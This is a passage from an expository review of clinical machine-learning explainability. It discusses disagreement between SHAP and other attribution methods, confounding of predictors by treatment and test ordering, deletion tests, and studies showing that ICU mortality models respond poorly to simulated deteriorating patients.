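The 2023 paper describes the recorded triggers as "true causes", and the 2022 paper interprets its explanations in a similar way. For one patient, a low respiratory rate and the oxygen saturation contributed most to the prediction, which the paper interprets as respiratory failure of the kind excess opioids would cause. For another, low blood pressure with a low temperature suggested sepsis. A doctor might well make the same guesses, but no one can confirm them from the alarm log, which records only that a measurement crossed a limit.

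Low oxygen saturation can come from pneumonia, an opioid overdose or a blood clot in the lungs. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, an overdose with an antidote and a clot with blood thinners. An explanation that ranks oxygen saturation highest would match the alarm's trigger in all three cases, but it would not help a doctor choose between the treatments.

One illness can also set off different alarms. When a patient bleeds, the heart rate often rises before the blood pressure falls, and the hospital's alarm limits partly determine which alarm comes first. If the hospital lowered its heart rate limit, the recorded trigger could change from blood pressure to heart rate even though the bleeding was the same.

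The trigger also doesn't show what the model used. Suppose a model predicts a blood pressure alarm because the patient's heart rate has been climbing. A faithful explanation would rank heart rate first, which would count as a mismatch because the alarm was for blood pressure. The kidney task of Hardt and colleagues had the same weakness. The Brisbane comparison measures how well the top feature forecasts the type of alarm. That could be useful on a ward, but it doesn't test whether the explanation identifies the medical cause or is faithful to the model.

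### Different explanations for the same patient

Brankovic and her team also compared the methods' explanations for the same patients. All the methods ranked the same feature first in 84% of cases. They agreed on the top two features, in either order, in 20% of cases, and on the top three in fewer than 3%. In a second dataset, on children's readmission to hospital, they agreed on the top feature in 55% of cases and on the top two in under 1%.

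The 84% agreement is probably too favourable. Length of stay or another administrative feature ranked first in 37% of the tree model's explanations, but in only 2.7% of those from deep Taylor decomposition. If both figures covered the same patients, the top features would differ for at least 34% of them, so agreement could not exceed 66%. The 84% may therefore come from a narrower set of cases, such as patients whose alarms both models predicted correctly.

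A simpler explanation for the sharp fall in agreement after the top feature is that several features describe the same vital sign. When a patient's oxygen is dropping, the latest value, minimum and average are all low, and each is a separate feature. Two methods can both highlight oxygen but through different features, which counts as a disagreement when the names have to match.

The rankings over all patients were more alike. The table shows the top five from the first of five training runs.

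| Rank | Logistic regression, weights | Boosted trees, SHAP | Network, SHAP | Network, deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Oxygen saturation | Number of vital signs recorded |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Length of stay | Length of stay |
| 3 | Respiratory rate | Systolic pressure | Systolic pressure | Oxygen saturation |
| 4 | Lowest systolic pressure | Number of vital signs recorded | Number of vital signs recorded | Systolic pressure |
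| 5 | Diastolic pressure | Lowest oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow | Oxygen flow |

The two methods applied to the network identify the same five features, but the rank correlation within those five is only 0.3. A reader who saw only this table would not expect the methods to disagree so often about individual patients.

The type of network also matters. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues used a convolutional network on data from the same hospital. For that network, deep Taylor decomposition ranked level of consciousness first and length of stay outside the top five.

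SHAP can rank features differently for the trees and the network and be correct about both, because the two models may use different features. If SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition disagree about the same network, at least one may be misleading, or both may be legitimate but divide up the prediction by different rules. Agreement with the alarm log cannot show which is the case.

Practitioners have no standard way to resolve such conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and finance companies, and 21 said they often found that explanation methods disagreed. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or no way to resolve the conflict.

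Clinicians seem less troubled by such differences. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, who were shown two cases based on the Brisbane ward model. In one case, the top factor from one explanation method matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the three factors from the other method did. In the other case, both methods included the trigger but ranked it differently. The participants generally accepted the differences as long as the alert was accurate. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and look for the problem at the bedside. Ten of the 14 participants wanted physiological trends instead of routine figures, and another nurse thought length of stay added little because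 staff already know that long stays carry risks.

This tolerance makes sense if the alert is mainly meant to bring someone to the patient. But clinicians on a ward do not know in advance whether an alert is correct. Both alerts in the study were correct, so the interviews cannot show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians recognise a false alarm.

### Creatinine, urea and the total for the kidneys

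Correlated measurements can produce different rankings even when two models make the same predictions. Creatinine and urea usually rise together when the kidneys fail. Suppose they always move together, and measure each feature in standard deviations from its average. Model A gives creatinine a weight of 1.0 and ignores urea. Model B gives each of them 0.5. Both give lactate 0.7. For a patient who is one standard deviation above average on all three, the contributions to the log-odds of death are:

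| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Urea | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lactate | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Kidney total | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.7 |

From a starting risk of 10%, both models predict 38%, and the kidney measurements together contribute 1.0 in each. But creatinine comes first in model A and lactate in model B, so a doctor might conclude that A is mainly about the kidneys and B about the circulation.

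Some versions of SHAP take the correlation into account. Once either creatinine or urea is known, the other adds no information, so these versions divide the 1.0 equally between them in both models. The two explanations then become identical, with lactate first, but model A's explanation gives urea 0.5 although the model ignores it. These versions show which measurements carry information about the prediction, while the version in the table shows which ones the model's formula uses.

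Retraining can produce the same kind of reversal without any change in method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares the SHAP rankings of 50 boosted-tree models trained on the same breast cancer data. For four pairs of features with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, the order within the pair flipped in 28% to 48% of comparisons (random ordering would give 50%). Each ranking may describe its own model correctly, but a researcher who trains only one model could publish an order that another run would reverse. The paper argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful and stable while also ordering every pair.

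*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found larger shifts between the separate models within an ensemble trained on data from the Framingham heart study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model and near the bottom in some others.

### Comparing organ systems

One remedy is to compare organ systems instead of single features. SHAP values are additive, so a researcher can sum them separately for the kidneys, lungs and circulation, then check whether two models, or a model and a doctor, agree on which system matters most. In the Brisbane study, David Cook similarly advised against counting exact matches of rank, because vital signs depend on each other and different groups of them can indicate the same kind of deterioration.

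Grouping variables would also make the alarm comparison fairer. When a patient's lungs get worse, staff may turn up the oxygen, which keeps the saturation steady for a while. An explanation with oxygen flow at the top would then be a sensible warning of a later saturation alarm, but it counted as a mismatch because oxygen flow was not among the recorded triggers. It would count as a match if oxygen flow and saturation were both in a lung group.

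*groupShapley* (2021) describes a more direct calculation, which treats each group of features as a single player in the game behind SHAP. The result can differ from the sum of the features' individual SHAP values. Suppose a model adds 0.6 only when creatinine, urea and lactate are all high. Ordinary SHAP gives each feature 0.2, so the two kidney markers, creatinine and urea, get 0.4 in total and lactate gets 0.2. If creatinine and urea form one group, that group and lactate get 0.3 each.

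Totals for organs also hide some of the faults that earlier inspections found. If creatinine adds 0.8 and urine output subtracts 0.8, the kidney total is zero, the same as if the model had used neither measurement. A plausible total for the blood would have hidden the outdated clotting test in Münster. Choosing the groups also takes judgement, since lactate can point to the circulation or the liver. Grouping makes chance agreement more likely too, because two random choices from six organ systems match one time in six, compared with one in 80 for 80 separate features.

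Models A and B had identical kidney totals for the earlier patient, but their predictions can differ widely for another. Suppose bleeding in the gut has raised a second patient's urea to three standard deviations above average, while creatinine is average and lactate is one standard deviation above. Model A predicts a risk of 18% for this patient and model B predicts 50%.

Sometimes the relation between two measurements matters more than either one alone. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of heart rate and blood pressure. Uncorrelated changes in the two can be a sign of instability, while correlated changes need not be worrying. The paper's method can therefore score a set of measurements jointly.

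### Deleting features to test an explanation

A deletion test, like the one Yeo and colleagues used, checks faithfulness without a doctor or an alarm log. Researchers replace the top-ranked features with neutral values and measure how much the prediction changes. The two usual measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without the top features})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x \text{ with only the top features})$$

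where p is the predicted probability. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the top features alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. The table applies both measures to model A and the patient with a 38% risk, using averages as the neutral values. The last column multiplies comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency.

| Feature ranked first | Risk without it | Risk with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined score |
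|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 18% | 23% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Lactate | 23% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Urea | 38% | 10% | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

The test correctly ranks creatinine above lactate for model A. In model B, removing creatinine lowers the predicted risk only to 27%, while removing lactate lowers it to 23%, so the test ranks lactate higher. Each model's own ranking passes the test, though a doctor might accept only one of them.

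When features are correlated, deletion creates patients who hardly exist, such as one with high urea and average creatinine. Few such patients appear in the training data, so a complex model may respond oddly to them. Hourly records pose another problem because neighbouring measurements contain much of the same information as the deleted value. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore replaced an important measurement with the previous one, which removes the latest change.

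Their simulated data show that a deletion test can favour the wrong method. In one simulation, the correct answer changed when a particular feature spiked, so the researchers knew which measurements mattered. Removing the measurements that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the model's AUROC by 0.375, compared with 0.323 for the researchers' method. But their method was better at finding the real spikes, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87 compared with 0.67. The drop for integrated gradients varied widely between runs, so its lead in the deletion test may be due to chance.

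In March 2026, Fan, Wu and colleagues published a larger comparison using MIMIC-IV, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They trained three neural networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They used the combined score above to rate six explanation methods, plus one that highlighted features at random, on about 1,000 samples.

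| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weighted by gradients | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The attention method works only on networks with attention, so it has six comparisons instead of nine. GIM is a gradient method designed for language models, and DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random highlighting in a third of the comparisons. If a hospital had shown staff LIME explanations for a network where LIME did worse, those explanations would have been no more faithful than features picked at random.

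Attention did well here but was rated poorly by the clinicians in Hardt and colleagues' study. The two findings may not conflict, because Fan and colleagues combined the attention weights with gradients, unlike plain attention, and measured the effect on predictions instead of asking whether the highlighted results made medical sense. The networks also limit how far the results generalise. One of them, a transformer, predicted length of stay correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 58% and 59% for the others, and this was the only case in which the attention method did not do well. The table shows how often each method beat random highlighting but not by how much, so even a method that always won may have done so narrowly.

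Speed also matters if a hospital wants to explain every prediction. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 mortality samples would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and the attention method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. They advise against using SHAP and LIME for such networks. This advice does not apply to the boosted trees in Brisbane, because SHAP has a much faster exact calculation for that type of model.

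A deletion test could also clarify the Brisbane cases in which length of stay ranked first. If replacing it with an average value lowered the predicted risk more than replacing any vital sign did, the explanation was probably faithful and the model depended on how long the patient had been in hospital. If the risk barely changed, the explanation misrepresented the model. Both kinds of case count as mismatches when explanations are compared with the alarm log.

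## Predictors that reflect treatment and testing instead of physiology

Length of stay was easy to notice in the Brisbane rankings because it is plainly not a vital sign. Other features sound like facts about a patient's body, but their values depend partly on what doctors and nurses did. The best-known case is from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die.

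### Asthma and death from pneumonia

One project compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a program that produces readable rules, and one of its rules linked a history of asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

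Treatment can reverse an association. Suppose, for example, that early intensive care cuts everyone's risk of death by 70%, but asthmatic patients are much more likely to get it.

| | Share who get early intensive care | Deaths with it | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 6% | 20% | 7.4% |
| No asthma | 10% | 3.6% | 12% | 11.2% |

Asthmatic patients die more often than others under either kind of care. They die less often overall because most of them get the better care. A model that predicts death at the hospital door does not know which care will follow, so it can only learn the last column:

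$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_t P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, t)\,P(t \mid \text{asthma})$$

Here t is the kind of care. The first factor is the risk under that care, and the second is how often doctors chose it.

This model would do well in an ordinary accuracy test because the test patients come from the same hospitals, where doctors treat asthma the same way, so about 7.4% of the asthmatic patients die, as predicted. The prediction becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit. If the hospital sends 1,000 asthmatic patients home because their risk looks low, they lose the treatment that kept it low, and 200 of them die instead of 74. Caruana notes that the same model would suit a health insurer, presumably because an insurer only needs to forecast what happens under existing care.

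### Finding and repairing the pattern

People noticed the error because they could read the rule and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what other such patterns the networks contained. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and a network might then advise against admitting them. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could fix that by correcting a single weight.

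The asthma example is a good reason to compare models with medical knowledge, as long as the comparison covers the direction of each effect. A feature ranking would have shown only that asthma mattered, which doctors would accept.

Even the direction of the association looks wrong only when treatment more than cancels the danger. Suppose that 50% of the asthmatic patients in the table got early intensive care instead of 90%. Then 13% of them would die, compared with 11.2% of the others. The model would link asthma with a slightly higher risk, and a clinician would probably approve. But its prediction would be far below the 20% risk that these patients face with ordinary care.

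In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained the kind of model that the Münster physicians later inspected. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the researchers of the 1990s had not recognised as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they want further investigation before anyone edits the curves.

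Deleting the asthma curve gives asthmatic patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which still understates their risk without intensive care. Redrawing the curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk requires an estimate of how much. The hospital's records are a poor source for that estimate because few asthmatic patients got ordinary care, and those who did may have been the mildest cases. Withholding intensive care from other asthmatic patients to measure the risk would be unethical. A corrected model may also score worse on the hospital's own records, because the original pattern holds there.

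Caruana advises keeping a suspect feature in the model, probably because related features, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect if it were removed before training. The misleading pattern would then be spread over several curves, each harder to recognise than a single curve labelled "asthma".

### A normal breath of 500 ml

Hardt and colleagues found a similar problem in intensive care that is harder to spot. A tidal volume (the amount of air in one breath) of 500 ml is normal for an adult, but in their data it was associated with a high risk of death.

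A reading of 500 ml went with a higher risk partly because staff measure breath volume only in patients with a breathing tube, who are generally sicker. But the link remained when the team compared only patients with a tube. The rest of the link comes from how doctors set the ventilator. They can set a target volume, commonly 500 ml, or a pressure, which lets the volume vary more from breath to breath. They choose a target volume more often for serious cases and may switch to pressure as the patient improves, so a reading of 500 ml often means that the patient is still on the setting more common in serious cases.

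A doctor who saw tidal volume in a ranking would probably conclude that the model uses lung function. The risk curve would look wrong because a normal value raises the risk, but the measurements themselves are sound, unlike the clotting times in Münster. Comparing similar cases did not remove the effect. Explaining it required knowing how doctors on these units choose between ventilator settings.

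When the treatment is itself a feature, a helpful drug can look dangerous, which is why Hardt and colleagues left drugs such as norepinephrine out of their explanations. The pneumonia data had the opposite problem, where a dangerous condition looked safe because the treatment was hidden.

### What a test order reveals

Doctors often order a blood test because something worries them, so the order carries information before the result comes back. Hardt and colleagues cite a study of this effect, *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, by Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), which measured how well each laboratory test predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 tests, the mere presence of an order was significantly associated with survival. In a second comparison, the timing of the orders (the hour,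 the day of the week and how often doctors repeated the test) predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of 174 tests.

A white cell count ordered at ten in the morning may be routine, but someone probably had a specific reason to order one at three in the morning. The study's figures do not carry over directly to intensive care, because it included outpatients and followed people for years. The timing of tests would also be less informative in units that draw blood from every patient at fixed hours. Still, intensive care staff order more tests when a patient gets worse, and the Leiden readmission rules about frequent potassium and platelet tests suggest that the number of tests is informative in intensive care too.

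The Leiden rules at least name the number of tests openly. The same information can also enter through features that seem to describe only the body. Many mortality models use the worst value of the first day, and the more often staff measure something, the more extreme its worst value tends to be. Suppose that 5% of a stable patient's blood pressure readings fall below some limit by chance. With four readings a day, the probability that at least one falls below it is

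$$1 - 0.95^4 = 19\%$$

With hourly readings it is 71%. Two patients in the same condition can therefore have different values for "lowest blood pressure" because a nurse checked one of them more often. Hardt and colleagues cite earlier research showing that more frequent measurement raises the risk calculated by APACHE II, which also uses worst values.

### Lactate as a measurement and as a sign of worry

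Lactate is a more difficult case, because both its value and the decision to measure it are informative. Here are 1,000 invented patients.

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lactate test | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Normal lactate | 250 | 35 | 14% |
| High lactate | 150 | 45 | 30% |

Patients with a normal lactate died almost three times as often as patients without a test, because doctors tested those who looked ill. The log-odds of death rose by 1.13 from no test to a normal result, and by 0.97 from a normal to a high result. More than half of the total increase therefore comes from the decision to order the test.

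If the software stores a missing test as zero, the lactate feature records both whether clinicians ordered the test and what the result was. The feature will rank high, and an intensive care doctor will approve because high lactate is dangerous. The direction will also look right, since higher lactate goes with more deaths. But the doctor would approve even if the model had learned mostly from the order and little from the result.

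In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, most patients had a zero for urea, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk. The heart rate entry was zero for 91% of patients, and none of the remaining 9% had a rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the records had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered a zero. The heart rate feature therefore mainly separated patients with an abnormal rate from everyone else. The researchers noticed this only because the risk curve had an odd shape.

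Whether a model should use such signals depends on its purpose. A doctor's suspicion is evidence about a patient, and a model that leaves it out may be less accurate. The source of the information hardly matters for forecasting how many beds a unit will need next week. It matters more for advising the doctor who ordered the test, because part of the prediction then repeats that doctor's own concern.

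The signal also depends on testing habits, which can change. If the hospital in the table started to measure lactate in every patient, and the 600 previously untested patients all had normal results, the model would raise their predicted risk from 5% to 14%. It would predict 84 deaths among them instead of 30, although nothing about the patients had changed.

Researchers can estimate how much of a model's accuracy could come from these signals by training a second model only on which tests staff ordered and when, without the results. If its AUROC is close to the full model's, a plausible ranking is little evidence that the full model relies on physiology. The Boston study made much the same comparison for one test at a time. If the full model's AUROC is clearly higher, the results add predictive information, but the gap doesn't show how much the full model relies on results rather than orders.

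### Jumps in risk at treatment thresholds

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number, which can cause a sudden change in the risk curve at that number. In another invented example, the risk of death without treatment is 18% at a mean blood pressure of 66 mmHg and 20% at 64. Doctors give norepinephrine below 65, which cuts the risk by a third. The recorded risk is then 18% at 66 mmHg and about 13% at 64, so the patients with the lower pressure seem safer. A hospital that used this curve to decide who needs norepinephrine might withhold it from the patients it helps.

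*Death by Round Numbers* (2022), by Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, reports such patterns in hospital records. Some risk curves jump at round-number thresholds. Others fall where treatment becomes more aggressive, so sicker patients appear to be at lower risk than healthier ones. For example, patients with moderately raised creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had a higher risk of death than those with severely raised levels.

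A clinician who compared that creatinine curve with physiology would reject it, which would be sensible for a model that guides treatment. But the curve may also show that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from earlier treatment. Software that forces the curve to rise steadily would remove this evidence. Another possible explanation is that people on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine while their condition is stable. Caruana and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate model of hospital readmission. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came once or twice a week.

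Chang and colleagues found that tree-based models can also produce jumps that treatment did not cause. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity, insurance and access to care. They suggest that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or might be an artefact, since the estimates are less certain at that age. They propose training the model on another sample to see whether the jump persists. If it did, chance would be a less likely explanation, but finding out whether doctors were responsible would require data on how they treated patients on either side of the threshold.

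### Coronary disease in a meningitis model

Ouyang, Hamilton and Amal (2025) published an odd ranking in *Machine Learning for Early Detection of Meningitis* and accepted it, whereas in the earlier examples someone looked for the reason behind an odd pattern. They used MIMIC-III records of 214 patients with meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and 46,303 patients without it. The inputs were each patient's sex and thousands of diagnosis codes.

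The most important feature was coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. It was followed by a build-up of fluid in the brain, bleeding around the brain, and a reaction to a device or graft in the nervous system. Observation of a newborn for suspected infection ranked seventh and vaccination against hepatitis ninth. Ouyang and colleagues call the features "clinically plausible" and describe them as risk factors for meningitis. Their examples are brain conditions such as bleeding and fluid build-up, and they do not explain why coronary atherosclerosis ranked first.

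A likely reason is that the ranking does not show whether a code raises or lowers the predicted risk. Many patients in the Boston units come for heart surgery, and few of them have meningitis, so a code for coronary disease may lower the predicted risk. That would be reasonable for the model to learn, but it would not make coronary disease a risk factor. The newborn codes partly describe care, since one records that staff were watching for an infection and the other that a vaccination was due. Even the brain conditions may rank highly partly because of treatment. Surgeons often place a drain in patients with bleeding or excess fluid in the brain, and bacteria can enter along it.

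A more worrying possibility is that the model partly detects how the researchers edited the records. In one passage, the paper describes removing the admission in which doctors diagnosed meningitis, to keep the answer out of the inputs, but another passage suggests that the team kept other illnesses recorded at the same time. The paper doesn't describe removing any admissions for patients without meningitis. If the team did remove the whole admission, a meningitis patient with no earlier stay would have an empty list of diagnoses, and the absence of a common code, such as the one for coronary disease, would help the model identify meningitis patients.

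The accuracy figures cannot settle this, because the test patients' data were prepared the same way. The final model had an AUROC of 0.964 on 34 patients with meningitis and 34 without. On a harder set, in which each patient without meningitis had at least two of the top 100 features, its AUROC was 0.947 and its specificity fell from 91% to 79%. The three underlying models produced largely similar rankings, but they were all trained on the same codes. A simple check would be to count the codes per patient in each group and test how well that count alone predicts meningitis.

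The authors judged the plausibility of their own ranking, and their standard was loose enough to accept a heart disease as the top-ranked sign of a brain infection.

### Sepsis markers missing from the models

Comparing a ranking with clinical knowledge usually means checking whether the listed features make sense. An expected feature that is missing is easier to overlook. *Machine learning for early detection and prediction of sepsis* (Papapanagiotou, Karalis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies, published between 2019 and mid-2025, of adult intensive care patients. Heart rate, temperature and respiratory rate dominated the rankings. C-reactive protein and procalcitonin, two blood markers that doctors use when they suspect a serious infection, were rarely among the top predictors. Only a few models had C-reactive protein as an input, and even fewer had procalcitonin.

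The review attributes this largely to the records. Staff measure vital signs in every patient, but the databases often lack values for the two markers, and occasional tests can miss a marker's peak. Heart rate may therefore rank highly mainly because it was available. The odds that a study includes an explanation of its model have risen by about 67% a year. A clinician can find every feature in such an explanation sensible without realising that the model had no results from the test the clinician would have ordered first.

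The markers may be missing because of how the studies defined sepsis, rather than because the models learned the wrong biology. All 37 studies used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine a suspected infection with a rise in the SOFA score, and SOFA includes neither marker. A model trained to predict that definition can be expected to rely more on signs of organ failure. The definition also makes the outcome depend partly on care decisions. Researchers who apply it to past records usually identify a suspected infection from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so the model is partly predicting what doctors will do.

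Adding the markers would not fully solve the problem, because doctors order these tests when they suspect infection. In the Leiden team's replacement rule, the lack of a recent C-reactive protein test already counted as a sign of low risk.

In *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* (2026), procalcitonin was among the most influential features in two different models, along with age, oxygen saturation, respiratory rate and a ratio of two kinds of white blood cell. The paper describes these rankings as broadly consistent with clinical expectations, but notes that they do not show causation or rule out artefacts of the algorithms. The agreement between the two models does not show whether procalcitonin ranked high because of its level or because of which patients doctors chose to test.

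## Mortality models tested on simulated deteriorating patients

Researchers can test how a model responds to a measurement without an explanation method by changing the value in a patient's record, running the model again and comparing the two predictions. If oxygen saturation drops from 97% to 70% and the predicted risk of death stays at 3%, the model has failed to respond to a change that any intensive care doctor would recognise as dangerous. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, ran this test with 177,507 simulated patients, and most of the models did badly.

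### How the team made its patients

The team trained models to predict death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. It used 21,139 records from MIMIC-III, in which 13.2% of patients died, and 30,681 from eICU, in which 11.5% died. The team tested three models trained on MIMIC-III in the most detail. The logistic regression used summary figures, such as the average and the minimum, for each of 17 measurements. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that reads the hours in order and carries information forward. The channel-wise LSTM processes the measurements separately before combining them.

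The team created each simulated patient by altering the data of a real survivor with healthy values. In the simplest test, it held one vital sign near a chosen level for all 48 hours and left everything else unchanged. It repeated this with levels across the whole range of values in the database. In other tests, it changed two or six vital signs together, or the parts of the coma scale.

The team made 12 more patients with a gradient-based search, which changes a healthy record in small steps:

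$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}, \qquad L = -\ln(1-p)$$

Here x is the record, p is the LSTM's predicted risk, η is the step size and L is the LSTM's error for a patient who survived. Increasing L also increases p, so each step changes the record towards values that the LSTM rates as higher risk. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 patients should be rated as high risk. This search favours the LSTM because it uses the LSTM's own gradients to change the record.

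A model recognised a dangerous state if its predicted risk passed the alert threshold, which was about 0.22.

| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in a critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in critical ranges | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign getting worse | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs getting worse | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

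No model did well on all the tests. The logistic regression had negative weights for 13 of the 17 measurements. When the team raised six vital signs to dangerous levels, it always predicted a lower risk than for the original healthy patient.

Other kinds of model also gave mixed results. A random forest responded to most vital signs but not to very fast breathing. XGBoost and adaptive boosting barely reacted, although they had done well on ordinary test patients. A transformer, a newer kind of neural network, responded more than the LSTM but missed very slow breathing and high fever.

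Logistic regression did best on the coma scale. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a 1% risk of death for a patient with a score of 10 and a 58% risk for a less impaired patient with a score of 12. Its predicted risk also fell at the lowest scores. Breathing tubes may explain this fall, since Gennatas and colleagues found that an older version of the Boston database assigned the lowest score by default to patients with a tube.

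These percentages depend on how the team labelled its patients. Doctors reviewed only 18 of them. The team labelled the rest from published normal ranges, counting a patient as a death if a vital sign stayed in a critical range. This rule is too strict for some conditions. Many patients with two days of high blood sugar survive, so a predicted risk of 15% might be about right, but it would count as a failure. A flat or falling risk curve is better evidence of a fault than a missed threshold.

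### Blood pressure, oxygen and creatinine

Very low systolic pressure deprives the organs of blood, and very high pressure can cause a stroke, so predicted risk should rise at both extremes. The LSTM's risk curve had this U-shape. The logistic regression predicted higher risk at only one extreme, and the channel-wise LSTM's predictions changed too little to be useful. However, the LSTM predicted a very low risk at every diastolic pressure, even though systolic and diastolic pressure usually fall together. Of the three patients whose systolic pressure fell steadily, each LSTM raised an alert for two, and the logistic regression raised an alert for none.

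Low oxygen saturation should also raise the risk, because tissues cannot survive long without oxygen. The logistic regression's predicted risk rose substantially when saturation was low, but neither LSTM's did. Pias and colleagues note that saturation ranked only 15th among the LSTM's features, which fits its weak response. Elsewhere they call saturation a top feature, because the gradient search had lowered it in all three patients with several worsening signs. The LSTM raised an alert for all three, but their temperature had also fallen, and the LSTM responded to low temperature alone.

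Glucose and temperature both ranked high, yet the LSTM hardly responded to abnormal glucose or fever.

Unlike the previous team, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) varied a kidney measurement, creatinine, in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*. They pretrained a model on the records of about 340,000 patients at a Tokyo hospital to generate a patient's likely next events, such as test results, prescriptions and death. They then added 1, 3 or 5 mg/dL to the creatinine of patients admitted with covid-19, not all of them in intensive care, and simulated the next seven days 256 times for each patient. Simulated deaths increased with creatinine, as they should.

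Akagi and colleagues compared the simulated death rates with the real one, not with simulations that left creatinine unchanged. A model that predicted too many deaths in general would also pass that comparison. The further rise in simulated death rates with larger additions to creatinine is more convincing. Simulated prescriptions of the antiviral drug remdesivir fell as creatinine rose, consistent with guidelines that advised caution in patients with poor kidney function. The model therefore simulates doctors' reactions as well as the disease, so some of the extra deaths could reflect changes in treatment.

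### Why the models miss dangerous states

One likely cause is that extreme values were rare in the training data. Values for patients who died also overlapped heavily with those for survivors. Pias and colleagues tried to correct this by giving deaths more weight or generating extra examples of them from existing cases, but neither helped much. Both methods depend on the deaths already in the data, which cover few of the ways a patient can become critically ill.

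Accurate predictions for patients in rare states do little to improve a model's training objective. Neural networks like these usually learn by minimising their average error, measured as −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 patients breathe fewer than eight times a minute and 12 of them die, but the model gives each a 5% risk. Correcting this to 60% would lower the average error by only about 0.001, from perhaps 0.3. If 13% of all patients die, the correction could raise the AUROC by at most 0.005.

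Treatment probably matters too, though Pias and colleagues did not test this. Staff give oxygen when saturation falls, so the records contain very few patients who went two days without help. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by changing the treatment given to models that forecast a patient's next measurements, including the pretrained model Chronos-2. When the researchers removed drug doses or swapped them between patients, the forecasts moved in the pharmacologically correct direction only 36% to 44% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the models seem to have treated a drug partly as a sign of severe illness.

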